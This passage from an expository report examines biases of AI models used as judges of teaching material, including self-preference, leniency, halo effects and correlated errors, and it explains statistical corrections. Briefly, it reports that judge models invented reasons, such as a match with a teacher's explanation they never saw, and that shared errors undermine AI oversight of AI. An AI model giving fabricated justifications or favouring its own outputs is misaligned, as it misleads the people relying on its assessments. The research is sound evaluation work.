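| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

The ratios for simple instructions are uncertain. GPT-5's could be anywhere from 0.48 to 2.53, and among these six judges only Qwen's and Gemma's are clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio of 20 for programs is firmly established but easy to misread, because GPT-5 got 97% of its verdicts on programs right and the ratio therefore compares two small error rates. Its own failures were also harder to spot than other models'. When programs were grouped by difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and 0 in the easiest. Some of the remaining gap may not be favoritism, since a model that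 misreads a problem when writing a program may well misread it again when grading.

On the medical answers, GPT-5's self-preference added about 4.6 points out of 100 to its own total, after allowing for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B's added almost 11. Both figures are probably underestimates, because the five models whose votes set the reference included each judge or a model from its family. When Pombal and colleagues excluded the judge's family from the vote, GPT-5's self-preference ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy, so it is a particular risk when a model scores the tone or clarity of an explanation.

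Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that about as many models disfavor their own answers as favor them. They selected pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. For each of 20 other models, they measured how often it picked its own answer both when that answer was shown first and when it was shown second, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer when other models had written both. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others, and three showed no significant preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat favored itself most, picking its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored others most, picking its own answer 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%.

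A self-preference score near zero doesn't necessarily mean a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B scored almost exactly zero because it hardly ever picked the same answer again when the order of the answers was swapped. Skill at judging doesn't rule out self-preference either. LongCat-Flash-Chat identified clearly better answers 87% of the time, more often than any other model in the study. In *Beyond the Surface*, larger judges showed less self-preference, but most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes. Qwen2.5 overrated its own answers by 42 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters and by 2 at 14 billion.

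The results for Claude suggest that a model's reputation is a poor guide to whether it favors itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored itself in one study, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly disfavored itself in another. On simple instructions, Sonnet 4.5 showed no self-preference at its default setting, with a ratio of 0.98. Setting its reasoning effort to low, medium or high raised its accuracy from 84% to about 92%, but also raised the self-preference ratio to around 1.6. Yang and colleagues also rely on two models to decide which answers are equally good, and if those models overrate Claude's answers, Claude is right to choose the other answers.

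### Separating family preference from quality

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference separately from self-preference. Models from four open families wrote answers to 194 prompts. A different model from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, so no judge saw its own answers. The table gives the share of comparisons won, with ties counted as half a win.

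| Family | Score from its own judge | Its judge's average score for the other families | Average score from the other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

Comparing the first column of scores with the last shows how much each judge favours its own family, because the answers stay the same and only the judge changes. By this measure, Qwen and Yi are equally biased, at 7.6 points each, with Gemma at 8.4 and Llama at 3.4. The first two columns show how a judge scores its own family and how it scores the rest, so the gap between them also reflects differences in the quality of the answers. That gap is 16 points for Qwen, which makes it look heavily biased, but the other judges also scored Qwen's answers highest. They scored Yi's lowest, and Yi looks perfectly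 fair in the first two columns because its judge raised those weak answers to an average score.

Using human labels for part of the set didn't reduce the estimated preference, so a real difference in quality probably doesn't explain it. The judges reversed their choice on 55% of pairs when the order was swapped, and Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties. Counting them as ties hides some family preference, so the true figures may be higher. The study used models from 2024 and included no closed ones such as GPT or Claude.

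### Why judges prefer familiar writing

The leading explanation is that judges prefer predictable text. A language model assigns a probability to each next word or part of a word, and perplexity measures how low those probabilities are across a whole text. A model's own writing has low perplexity, and so does writing by models with similar training. In Awuni's panel, judges gave each word or part of a word a typical probability of about 50% in answers from a model in the same family, compared with 25% in answers from an unrelated model. Controlling for this difference reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because similar training could cause both.

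Perplexity doesn't fully explain the preference. A significant family effect remained in Awuni's data after the adjustment. Pombal and colleagues looked only at the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, where the judge's own writing had little advantage in familiarity. Judges were still 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failed programs as other models'. On the medical answers the ratio was only 1.03, so familiarity may account for most of the preference there.

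Judges may also recognize their own work. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each output. On programs, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own outputs that it said it had written and 0.72 for those it said it had not. This large difference could also arise because a model guesses that a program is its own when the program looks right to it, and then passes the program for the same reason.

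Length is a weaker explanation for self-preference. Self-preference did increase with length on programs and medical answers, perhaps because mistakes are harder to find in longer outputs. But when Spiliopoulou and colleagues added length to their regression, their estimates of self-preference and family preference hardly changed. The family effect in Awuni's panel also hardly changed when length was added. So judges don't seem to favor their own outputs merely because those outputs are longer.

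A model's preference for its own writing can depend partly on style. In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" style. Self-preference then fell by more than half in both Llama 3.1 models, from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2 in the 8B version and from 3.3 to 1.4 in the 70B version.

### What the remedies leave uncorrected

Hiding the author's name does little to stop an AI judge from favoring its own writing. It matters for human raters, who respond to a brand, but o1 wasn't told who had written the feedback and still favored its own, because the wording alone was enough. Rewriting every candidate text in one style does more to reduce this preference, but it also changes what the judge is scoring. That may be acceptable for accuracy, if someone checks that the rewriting hasn't added or fixed mistakes. It makes no sense for clarity or engagement,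 because those scores are meant to assess the original wording.

Using a judge from a different model family removes the most obvious source of bias and requires nothing extra if a suitable model is available. For a comparison between a GPT-based tutor and a Claude-based one, the judge should come from a third developer. Models from different companies may still write alike, though, because developers often train models on other models' output. Sharing a developer also doesn't guarantee favoritism, as GPT-4o showed none towards OpenAI's videos in EduVideoBench. A judge from another family can still be lenient or bad at the task, so its verdicts need to be compared with experts' verdicts, as any other judge's do.

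A panel of judges dilutes each member's preference for its own output. If one of five judges gives its own output an extra point, the average rises by only 0.2. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different model families on each criterion. On programs, the self-preference ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's output and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On simple instructions, no member's improvement was statistically significant. Voting can't remove errors that the judges share, and in this study the judges often wrongly passed the same outputs.

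The choice of judges also affects the results. When one of the judges in Awuni's study came from the same model family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel balanced across all four families. Family preference can't explain all of that difference, because replacing judges also changes the panel in other ways. If each generator's panel excludes only judges from its own family, different generators face different judges, some stricter than others. It is better to score every generator with one fixed panel that has no judges from any of the generators' families.

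Having judges assess separate criteria can reduce self-preference, but not consistently. In Pombal's tests on simple instructions, self-preference was much weaker with separate yes-or-no criteria than when judges compared two answers side by side, but about the same as when they gave a single overall score. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, then took the majority. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, but much of that came from a 70% reduction in LongCat-Flash-Chat, and the other three improved far less. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

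Separate criteria make the remaining bias easier to find. The five scores showed that o1 was too lenient when judging whether its own feedback gave away answers, so a teacher with limited time would know to check that first. A single total would have shown only that o1 overrated its feedback.

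## Leniency, length and errors the judge cannot see

A judge from an unrelated model family can still be biased. It may score everything too high, or give answers extra credit for length. It may also miss a mistake because it would make the same one itself. These faults need different remedies, and researchers have tested few of those remedies on teaching material.

### Leniency and bunched scores

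Suppose experts and two judges score five explanations out of 10:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| **Judge 1** | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| **Judge 2** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Both judges are two points too lenient on average. Judge 1 ranks the explanations exactly as the experts do, and subtracting two points from its scores gives the experts' scores. Judge 2 gives all five explanations an 8, so its scores can't rank them, and subtracting two points gives five 6s. A constant offset can also bunch scores at the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, a judge that adds two points to a 3, a 4 and a 5 has to give all three a 5.

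In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) compared three models' marks with an instructor's on 3,041 student answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university. On a ten-point scale, Qwen-flash marked 1.28 points higher than the instructor on average, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0.06 higher and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.55 lower. Yet all three models' marks correlated about equally well with the instructor's, at 0.79 to 0.82. In EduVideoBench, too, the judges gave much higher scores than the experts but ranked the generators in almost the same order.

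Real offsets are rarely constant, though. DeepSeek marked answers about software architecture 1.16 points too low and answers about Spring Boot, a tool for building web services, 0.32 too high. Adding 0.55 to all its marks would have made the Spring Boot marks worse.

Bunching is harder to correct. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) had GPT-5 mini write 24 explanations of why programs had failed a test. Twelve people, mostly graduate students in computer science, passed or failed each explanation on four criteria. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast did the same. The table gives averages for the three AI judges.

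| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by judges | Judges' agreement with individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| Explains the cause clearly | 78% | 93% | 74% |
| Suggests useful next steps | 90% | 96% | 88% |
| Brevity | 58% | 90% | 58% |

Porbeck and colleagues consider the judges a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria. But a program that passed every explanation would have agreed with people 91%, 78%, 90% and 58% of the time on the four criteria, at least as often as the judges did on each criterion. Kappa, calculated from the published rates, is between about −0.02 and 0.16 for every judge on every criterion.

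The sample made it hard for any judge to do better. On the first three criteria, each of the 24 explanations got a pass from at least half of the people, so there were no clear failures to catch. Brevity did produce failures, but people often disagreed about which explanations were too long, with about eight of the twelve giving the same verdict on a typical explanation. That disagreement limits how closely any judge could match them, but it doesn't explain why the judges failed only 10% of the explanations when people failed 42%.

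The scores were more informative when the explanations varied more. Porbeck and colleagues also generated explanations from 93 different combinations of evidence, such as the code, the test and the error message. In the runs that combined three kinds of evidence, DeepSeek fixed the bug 89% of the time with explanations in the top quarter by total score and 34% with those in the bottom quarter. It fixed the bug 50% of the time without any explanation. Some of this difference may come from the evidence, because the model fixing the bug received the same evidence as the model explaining it.

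In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with maths teachers. Claude gave 59 of a sample of 60 the top score for coherence, usually on the grounds that they contained no contradiction. Han and colleagues found that the judge's coherence scores tracked the human ratings of five generators better than its other scores did. That result means little, because four of the five generators had average coherence scores between 4.99 and 5.00, and the ranking depended on differences of less than a hundredth of a point.

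*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes the same problem in 12 judge models that scored answers one at a time without a reference. Most answers look good on their own, so the scores cluster near the top of the scale. Showing the judge two answers together can help, as it did for Landesberg's GPT-5 judge.

A reference answer can instead make a judge too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge used the official answers to mark GPT-4o's answers to questions about legislation. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and passed only 3% of those that people rejected. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected were correct but less specific than the official ones. A first filter that makes this kind of error discards some good material but lets little bad material through.

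Including answers of known quality can reveal bunching before many scores are collected. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, gives its judges three controls for each case: the model solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that merely repeats the facts. For the seasons example, the controls could be a correct explanation of the tilt, a good explanation of the tides, and the campfire paragraph. If the judge gives all three a 4 or 5 for accuracy, its other accuracy scores are of little use.

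### Length and coverage

AI judges may give extra credit for completeness that students don't find helpful. The clearest evidence comes from *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026), which used ratings from 321 first-year high school students in Japan. The students answered multiple-choice biology questions, received AI-generated feedback, and rated it from 1 to 3 on six criteria, such as ease of understanding. The 222 feedback messages were of six kinds, including one that emphasized keywords, one that offered praise, and one that covered everything needed to reach the correct answer.

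Six models then rated the same messages. They were told to respond as the student who had received the feedback, not as a teacher or expert. Furuhashi and colleagues found 92 cases, across 33 messages, where at least two models rated a message more than one point above the students' average on some criterion. They found only one case of a rating that far below the average. Comprehensive feedback accounted for 34 of the 92 cases (37%), while an equal split between the six kinds of feedback would have given it about 15.

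Seven of those 34 cases concerned ease of understanding, which students can judge well. Students are less reliable judges of whether feedback is correct or will help them later, so some of the other cases may reflect students undervaluing thorough feedback. Each message's average was based on only about three student ratings, which would produce some large gaps by chance but wouldn't put nearly all of them in the same direction.

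The study doesn't separate length from coverage, since feedback that includes everything is usually longer. The models also tended to overrate feedback with arrows and other symbols, perhaps because these make it look thorough. Some of their reasons were made up. One model cited a match with the teacher's explanation as its reason for trusting a message, but it had not been given any such explanation.

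The next table compares the models with the students as a group. The correlations use 36 averages, one for each combination of feedback type and criterion, so they measure how closely a model matched the students' preferences between types of feedback, not between individual messages.

| Model | Rank correlation with students | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.56 | 0.46 |
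| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Qwen3-VL 8B had the lowest average error against the students' scores but was the worst at ranking the feedback. It gave mostly middling scores, which are never far off on a three-point scale. GPT-5 was more lenient but more useful, so choosing a judge by average error alone would have led to the wrong choice.

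Predicting individual students' ratings was much harder, with correlations of around 0.1 for many of the models. Giving the models six of a student's earlier ratings raised the correlation in every case, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.48 when it also had the student's answers to a personality questionnaire. But extra information about students didn't consistently improve predictions of the group averages. Adding personality traits raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's correlation from 0.43 to 0.71 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.53 to 0.10.

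Porbeck's results suggest that adding brevity to the rubric may not solve the problem either. Counting words with software is more dependable. A teacher could set a word limit for the age group, then use the judge only to compare explanations of similar length. Otherwise, an explanation of summer that also covers solstices, leap years and the speed of Earth's orbit could outscore a shorter one that a twelve-year-old would follow.

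### One impression behind several scores

A halo effect occurs when a judge's general impression of an item influences the item's score on every criterion. In Zhao and colleagues' study of students' answers, the separate scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology correlated with each other at 0.82 to 0.99. For Qwen-flash, the reasoning and terminology scores together predicted about 98% of the variation in the coverage scores.

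Part of this correlation is real, because students who know more tend to do better on everything. The instructor gave only one overall mark, so we can't compare the models' correlations with a person's. But 98% leaves almost nothing specific to coverage, and a teacher who took a low coverage score as a sign of a particular weakness would usually be misreading a low overall mark.

The models' written comments also missed much of what was wrong. The instructor pointed out a misunderstanding in 15% of comments, compared with 5% to 7% for the models. On the weakest answers, the instructor's share was 32%, while the models stayed at 5% to 7% and mostly listed what was missing. Zhao and colleagues counted misunderstandings by searching for words such as "incorrect," so they may have overlooked some, and the models' comments were less than half as long as the instructor's. Still, a judge that mostly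 lists omissions might flag that the campfire paragraph doesn't mention the hemispheres, but not that its main idea is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test the obvious remedy of scoring each criterion in a separate prompt. They cite work in which models agreed with people more closely on one overall score than on separate criteria.

Anyone can check for a halo by changing one thing at a time. Replacing the distance explanation in the campfire paragraph with an equally lively one about the tilt should raise the accuracy score and leave the engagement score about the same. If the engagement score rises too, the judge isn't scoring the two criteria separately.

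### Order in pairwise comparisons

Running each pair in both orders, as *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) does, stops position from deciding the winner. It doubles the number of judgements and can leave many ties, as it did in Awuni's study. It helps to report ties caused by a changed verdict separately from pairs the judge called equal both times, since only the latter suggest similar quality.

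DeShong and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each response in its own prompt, but they lose the finer distinctions that a direct comparison allows.

### Mistakes the judge would make itself

A judge that attributes the seasons to Earth's distance from the sun will pass the campfire paragraph, however carefully the rubric is worded. Krumdick and colleagues measured how much such gaps in knowledge affect judging. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts then marked six models' answers as correct or incorrect, and five of those models judged the same answers.

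The table shows each judge's kappa with the experts when the judge marked one answer at a time. For each judge, the first row covers questions it had answered correctly itself, and the second covers questions it had got wrong.

| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
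| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, the judges were nearly useless on questions they couldn't answer themselves. An expert's answer largely fixed this, and the small Qwen model with an expert's answer judged better than GPT-4o without one. The judge's own answer helped little, which limits the value of having a judge solve the problem first. That method worked for GPT-4 on elementary maths because GPT-4 could solve the problems, but on harder questions the judge may be comparing a candidate answer with its own mistake.

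The reference answer has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with an expert's answer and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer after people had checked it. With an answer that people had deliberately made wrong, kappa fell to 0.21. Models also make mistakes when they write references. Of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. So a teacher can have a model draft the reference answers, but should check them before using them.

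Reference answers work best when a question has one right answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), of the start-up Hosho, found in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that a correct reference summary made judges worse at checking other summaries of the same news article. Adding the reference summary removed 82% of the precision that judges had gained from seeing the article. Like a summary, an explanation of the seasons can be written well in many ways, and a judge might mark down a sound one for differing from the reference. A list of essential facts and known misconceptions is probably safer than a single reference explanation.

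Judges also miss errors when they lack the source a text is supposed to follow. Kumar and colleagues had three judges check whether claims matched their sources, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims caught and the share of good claims accepted. The judges scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the source, where guessing gives 0.5, and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Providing the source improved scores far more than switching judges did, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. A judge checking an explanation against a textbook chapter should therefore have the relevant part of the chapter in its prompt.

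The same applies when a generator revises its drafts using the judge's comments. In one of Kumar's experiments, a model's drafts met 84% of their requirements, but only 70% after the model followed comments from a judge that hadn't seen the task. Simply telling the model to revise brought the figure to 87%.

### Why another judge may not help

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge misses 20% of the bad explanations, and the majority decides. If the misses are independent, three judges together miss about 10% and five miss about 6%. Now suppose that half of each judge's misses are explanations that every judge misses. Three judges together then miss about 13% and five miss 11%, and adding more judges like these cannot bring the rate below 10%.

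Models tend to share mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often two models gave the same answers than their accuracy alone would predict. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

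Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without a reference answer. Each gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to its own, even after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, greatly overestimated two models and ranked the weaker one higher. It accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, these models were right 41% and 51% of the time, respectively.

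More recent judges show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language models with a cheaper kind of scoring model. On a set of graded health answers, the language models repeated the cheaper model's wrong verdicts 56% of the time, compared with the 28% expected if their errors were independent. The median of the three language models' scores was no more accurate than the best single judge on any test set. That comparison favors the single judge, because the researchers chose it using the same results. Panels can still be worthwhile. DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which several small judges from different model families agreed with human ratings more closely than one large judge did.

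Close agreement between AI judges can also hide a dispute among experts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes one Thai law exam answer that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. All three models and the examiner who gave it a 1 identified that the answer didn't name the decisive legal provision. The models differed from that examiner in how heavily they weighed the omission, and a fourth model would probably not have settled how much it should count.

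### What stronger models change

A stronger judge can answer more questions, so it misses fewer factual errors for lack of knowledge. The best models of late 2026 can explain why we have seasons and answer almost any other question on a school syllabus. The large gap that Krumdick and colleagues found on questions the judge couldn't answer should therefore rarely arise with school material. It may still arise in specialist college courses, or where a local syllabus departs from common usage.

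However, knowing the answer doesn't guarantee good marking. GPT-4o agreed only moderately with the experts even on questions it had answered correctly. If the trend that Goel and colleagues found continues, the remaining mistakes will also be harder to catch with a second model, because it will more often make the same ones.

Judging whether an answer is correct may also require information that the judge doesn't have. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4, a much newer judge, to score a chatbot's answers to students' questions about policies. The judge's kappa with human raters was 0.40 on whether an answer followed the retrieved policy text, which the judge could see, but 0.14 on whether the answer was correct. It was also more lenient than people on correctness. The judge could compare an answer with the retrieved text, but couldn't tell from that text whether the chatbot had retrieved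 the right policy.

A stronger model may be better at spotting terms that are too advanced for the students' age, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was in Irigoyen's study, but someone still has to tell it what a particular class has covered. Newer models don't always predict students' reactions better. Among the judges of the Japanese students' feedback, Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked the kinds of feedback less accurately than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

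Teaching approach is even harder to judge, because experts who have all the relevant information may still disagree. One teacher might want students to work out from a globe and a lamp why the Earth's tilt matters, while another would explain it first and use the globe afterwards. A stronger model can describe the case for each approach, but it can't tell which one a particular teacher wants unless the rubric specifies it.

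## Correcting a judge's scores with a sample of expert ratings

A team can use expert ratings to improve a judge's results as well as to measure how good the judge is. People use the word "calibration" for at least three ways of improving the results. One is to revise the judge's prompt until the judge agrees better with experts. Another is to convert the judge's scores to the experts' scale. The third is to correct an estimate for a whole collection, such as the share of explanations that are fit to use, without changing the scores of individual explanations.

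### Revising the prompt

Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body in the UK, runs Aila, an AI assistant that helps teachers plan lessons. *Improving Quality and Safety in AI-Generated Lessons* (Clark, Henkel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Oak had GPT-4o score Aila's lessons on 24 criteria and then tried to bring its scores on one criterion closer to teachers' judgment. That criterion was whether the wrong answers in a multiple-choice quiz are similar enough to the right one to be a challenge. One weak question asked what the Atacama Desert is known for. The right answer, "Being one of the driest places on Earth," stood out because its grammar differed from that of wrong answers such as "Its tropical beaches."

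GPT-4o was much stricter than the teachers. In 313 comparisons, it scored lower than the teacher 74% of the time and gave the same score 19% of the time. The team studied the reasons teachers had given for scores of 1, 3 and 5, then added descriptions and examples of good and bad wrong answers to the prompt. Exact matches rose from 19% to 27%, and quadratic weighted kappa from 0.17 to 0.32.

Agreement with the teacher was still poor. Clark and colleagues prefer a strict judge to a lenient one because it flags more possible problems. But when the revised judge gave a question a 1, the teacher had also given it a 1 only 22% of the time, up from 19% before the revision.

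It is also unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to new quizzes. The new guidance came from teachers' comments on rated questions, and the paper describes no separate set of questions for testing it. Each question had only one teacher's rating, so the prompt may reflect individual teachers' tastes.

Choosing the prompt that agrees best with an expert inflates measured agreement, even if none of the prompts contains a rated item. Suppose ten prompts all truly agree with the expert 70% of the time. On 50 items, each prompt's measured agreement will typically be off by six or seven points. If those errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 80% by luck. Prompts for the same model share many mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but measuring it requires items that weren't used to choose the prompt.

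The team therefore has to set some items aside before it starts revising and measure agreement on those. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) holds that even informal changes, such as rewording the prompt after looking at a few disagreements, make the items involved unusable for this measurement. If the team measures agreement on the reserved items, dislikes the result and revises again, it needs new items for the next measurement.

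### Converting scores to the experts' scale

The simplest conversion is a shift, which subtracts the average gap between the judge's and experts' scores from every judge score. A linear map, a + b × the judge's score, can also stretch or compress the scale. A monotonic map can replace each judge score with any value, as long as the values never decrease as the judge's score rises.

Suppose experts rate 40 explanations, ten at each of four judge scores:

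| Judge's score | Experts' average | After a shift | After a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The experts' averages never fall as the judge's score rises, so a monotonic map can use them directly. This map shows that a 4 from this judge is a poor score, which the shift and the linear map partly hide. But it needs enough expert-rated items at every judge score. If only three of the explanations had received a 4, their average of 2.4 would be mostly noise.

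None of these conversions can correct a wrong ranking. If the judge gives the campfire paragraph a 5 and a dull but correct explanation a 4, the monotonic map turns the scores into 4.2 and 2.4, and the campfire paragraph still ranks higher. A map that reversed the two would also reverse every other 4 and 5. Tied scores stay tied. Separate maps for each subject can change the order of items from different subjects, but not the order of items within a subject.

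A fitted linear map also pulls scores toward the average. If the judge's and experts' scores correlate at r, the converted scores spread r times as widely as the experts'. EduVideoBench's correlation of 0.39 would give the converted scores about two-fifths of the specialists' spread. Few clips would reach a high cutoff, even if the specialists would have scored many above it.

### Correcting a pass rate

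A judge's pass rate mixes good items that it rightly passes with bad ones that it wrongly passes. Write p for the judge's pass rate, t for the true share of good items, g for the share of good items it passes, and b for the share of bad items it fails. Then

p = t × g + (1 − t) × (1 − b)

Solving for t gives the corrected pass rate:

t = (p + b − 1) / (g + b − 1)

The formula comes from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges. Suppose a judge passes 88% of a large set of explanations, and expert ratings show that it passes 98% of good ones and fails 50% of bad ones. The true share of good explanations is

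(0.88 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.38 / 0.48 ≈ 0.79

In a set of 1,000, about 792 would be good and 208 bad. The judge would pass 776 of the good ones and 104 of the bad ones, or 880 in all.

The corrected result is only as reliable as the estimate of how often the judge catches bad items. The table treats the other two figures as exact and shows what happens when the judge caught half of the bad items that experts rated.

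| Bad items rated | 95% range for the share it fails | Resulting range for the true pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24%–76% | 54%–87% |
| 20 | 30%–70% | 64%–85% |
| 50 | 37%–63% | 71%–84% |
| 100 | 40%–60% | 74%–83% |

With ten bad items, the correction can't distinguish a generator that gets nearly half its explanations wrong from one that is about as good as the judge's raw figure suggests. Finding ten bad items takes a random sample of about 48, because a fifth of the output is bad.

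The number of good items in the sample matters too. If the 98% pass rate on good items came from 49 passes in 50, the true rate could be as low as 90%, which alone would raise the corrected pass rate to about 96%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest running a small pilot to find out which kind of error is harder to estimate precisely, then choosing the mix of good and bad items accordingly. Under their formula for the uncertainty, nearly equal numbers of each work best in this example.

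Dividing by g + b − 1 also magnifies errors. Here the divisor is 0.48, so a one-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes an error of about two points in the corrected rate. If a judge passes good and bad items equally often, the divisor is zero and no correction is possible.

### Correcting an average

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) works for average scores as well as pass rates. Experts rate a random sample of the items, and the estimate is

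judge's mean over all items + mean of (expert's score − judge's score) on the rated sample

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 explanations an average score of 4.2 out of 5. Experts rate 50 of them and average 3.6, while the judge's average for the same 50 is 4.1. The judge scored these 0.5 higher than the experts did, and subtracting 0.5 from 4.2 gives an estimate of 3.7 for the whole collection. This is slightly higher than the experts' average because the judge's scores suggest that the sample was a little weaker than the collection.

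PPI helps when the gap between the experts' and the judge's scores varies less than the experts' scores do. If the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, their average over 50 items has a standard error of 0.14. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.6, PPI cuts the standard error to about 0.09. An erratic judge would make the estimate less precise, so PPI++, a refined version, gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict the experts' scores less well.

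Subtracting 0.5 from all 1,000 scores would give the same average, but Arawjo points out that it would be a mistake to then treat the adjusted scores as 1,000 expert ratings. The standard error would appear to be about 0.03 because the calculation would ignore the uncertainty in the 0.5.

Arawjo shows how uncorrected scores can mislead, using 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Six models scored the essays, and their average score agreed well with two human raters on a sample (weighted kappa 0.66). A test on the models' raw scores found a significant difference in quality between topics (p = 0.0002), but human ratings of all the essays showed none (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. A corrected test, using 30 human-rated essays per topic, also found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Biases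 this small could also lead a school comparing two generators to conclude wrongly that one is better.

For pass rates, PPI is usually more precise than the formula in the previous section. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved this for large random samples in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). The next table applies their formulas to the judge that passed 88%, assuming that experts rate 100 random items and the judge scores a very large number.

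| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Experts' pass rate alone | 4.1 |
| Corrected pass rate | 5.4 |
| PPI | 3.3 |
| PPI++ | 3.2 |

The corrected pass rate does worse here than one based on the human ratings alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same in practice when they tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on chatbot comparisons. For all seven, the human ratings alone would have given a more precise estimate. But on AlpacaEval, another set of chat questions, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for the correction to be worthwhile.

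However, PPI needs a rated sample that resembles the collection. Suppose a team has added bad explanations until half of its rated set is bad. Experts pass 50% of that set and the judge passes 74%, so PPI subtracts the 24-point difference from the judge's 88% pass rate on the collection and reports 64%. The corrected pass rate is still 79%, because it uses the judge's behavior on good and bad items separately. This method assumes that the added explanations are as hard to catch as the generator's own mistakes. If the judge catches the added ones more easily, the correction will overstate the generator's pass rate.

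### How many expert ratings a judge can save

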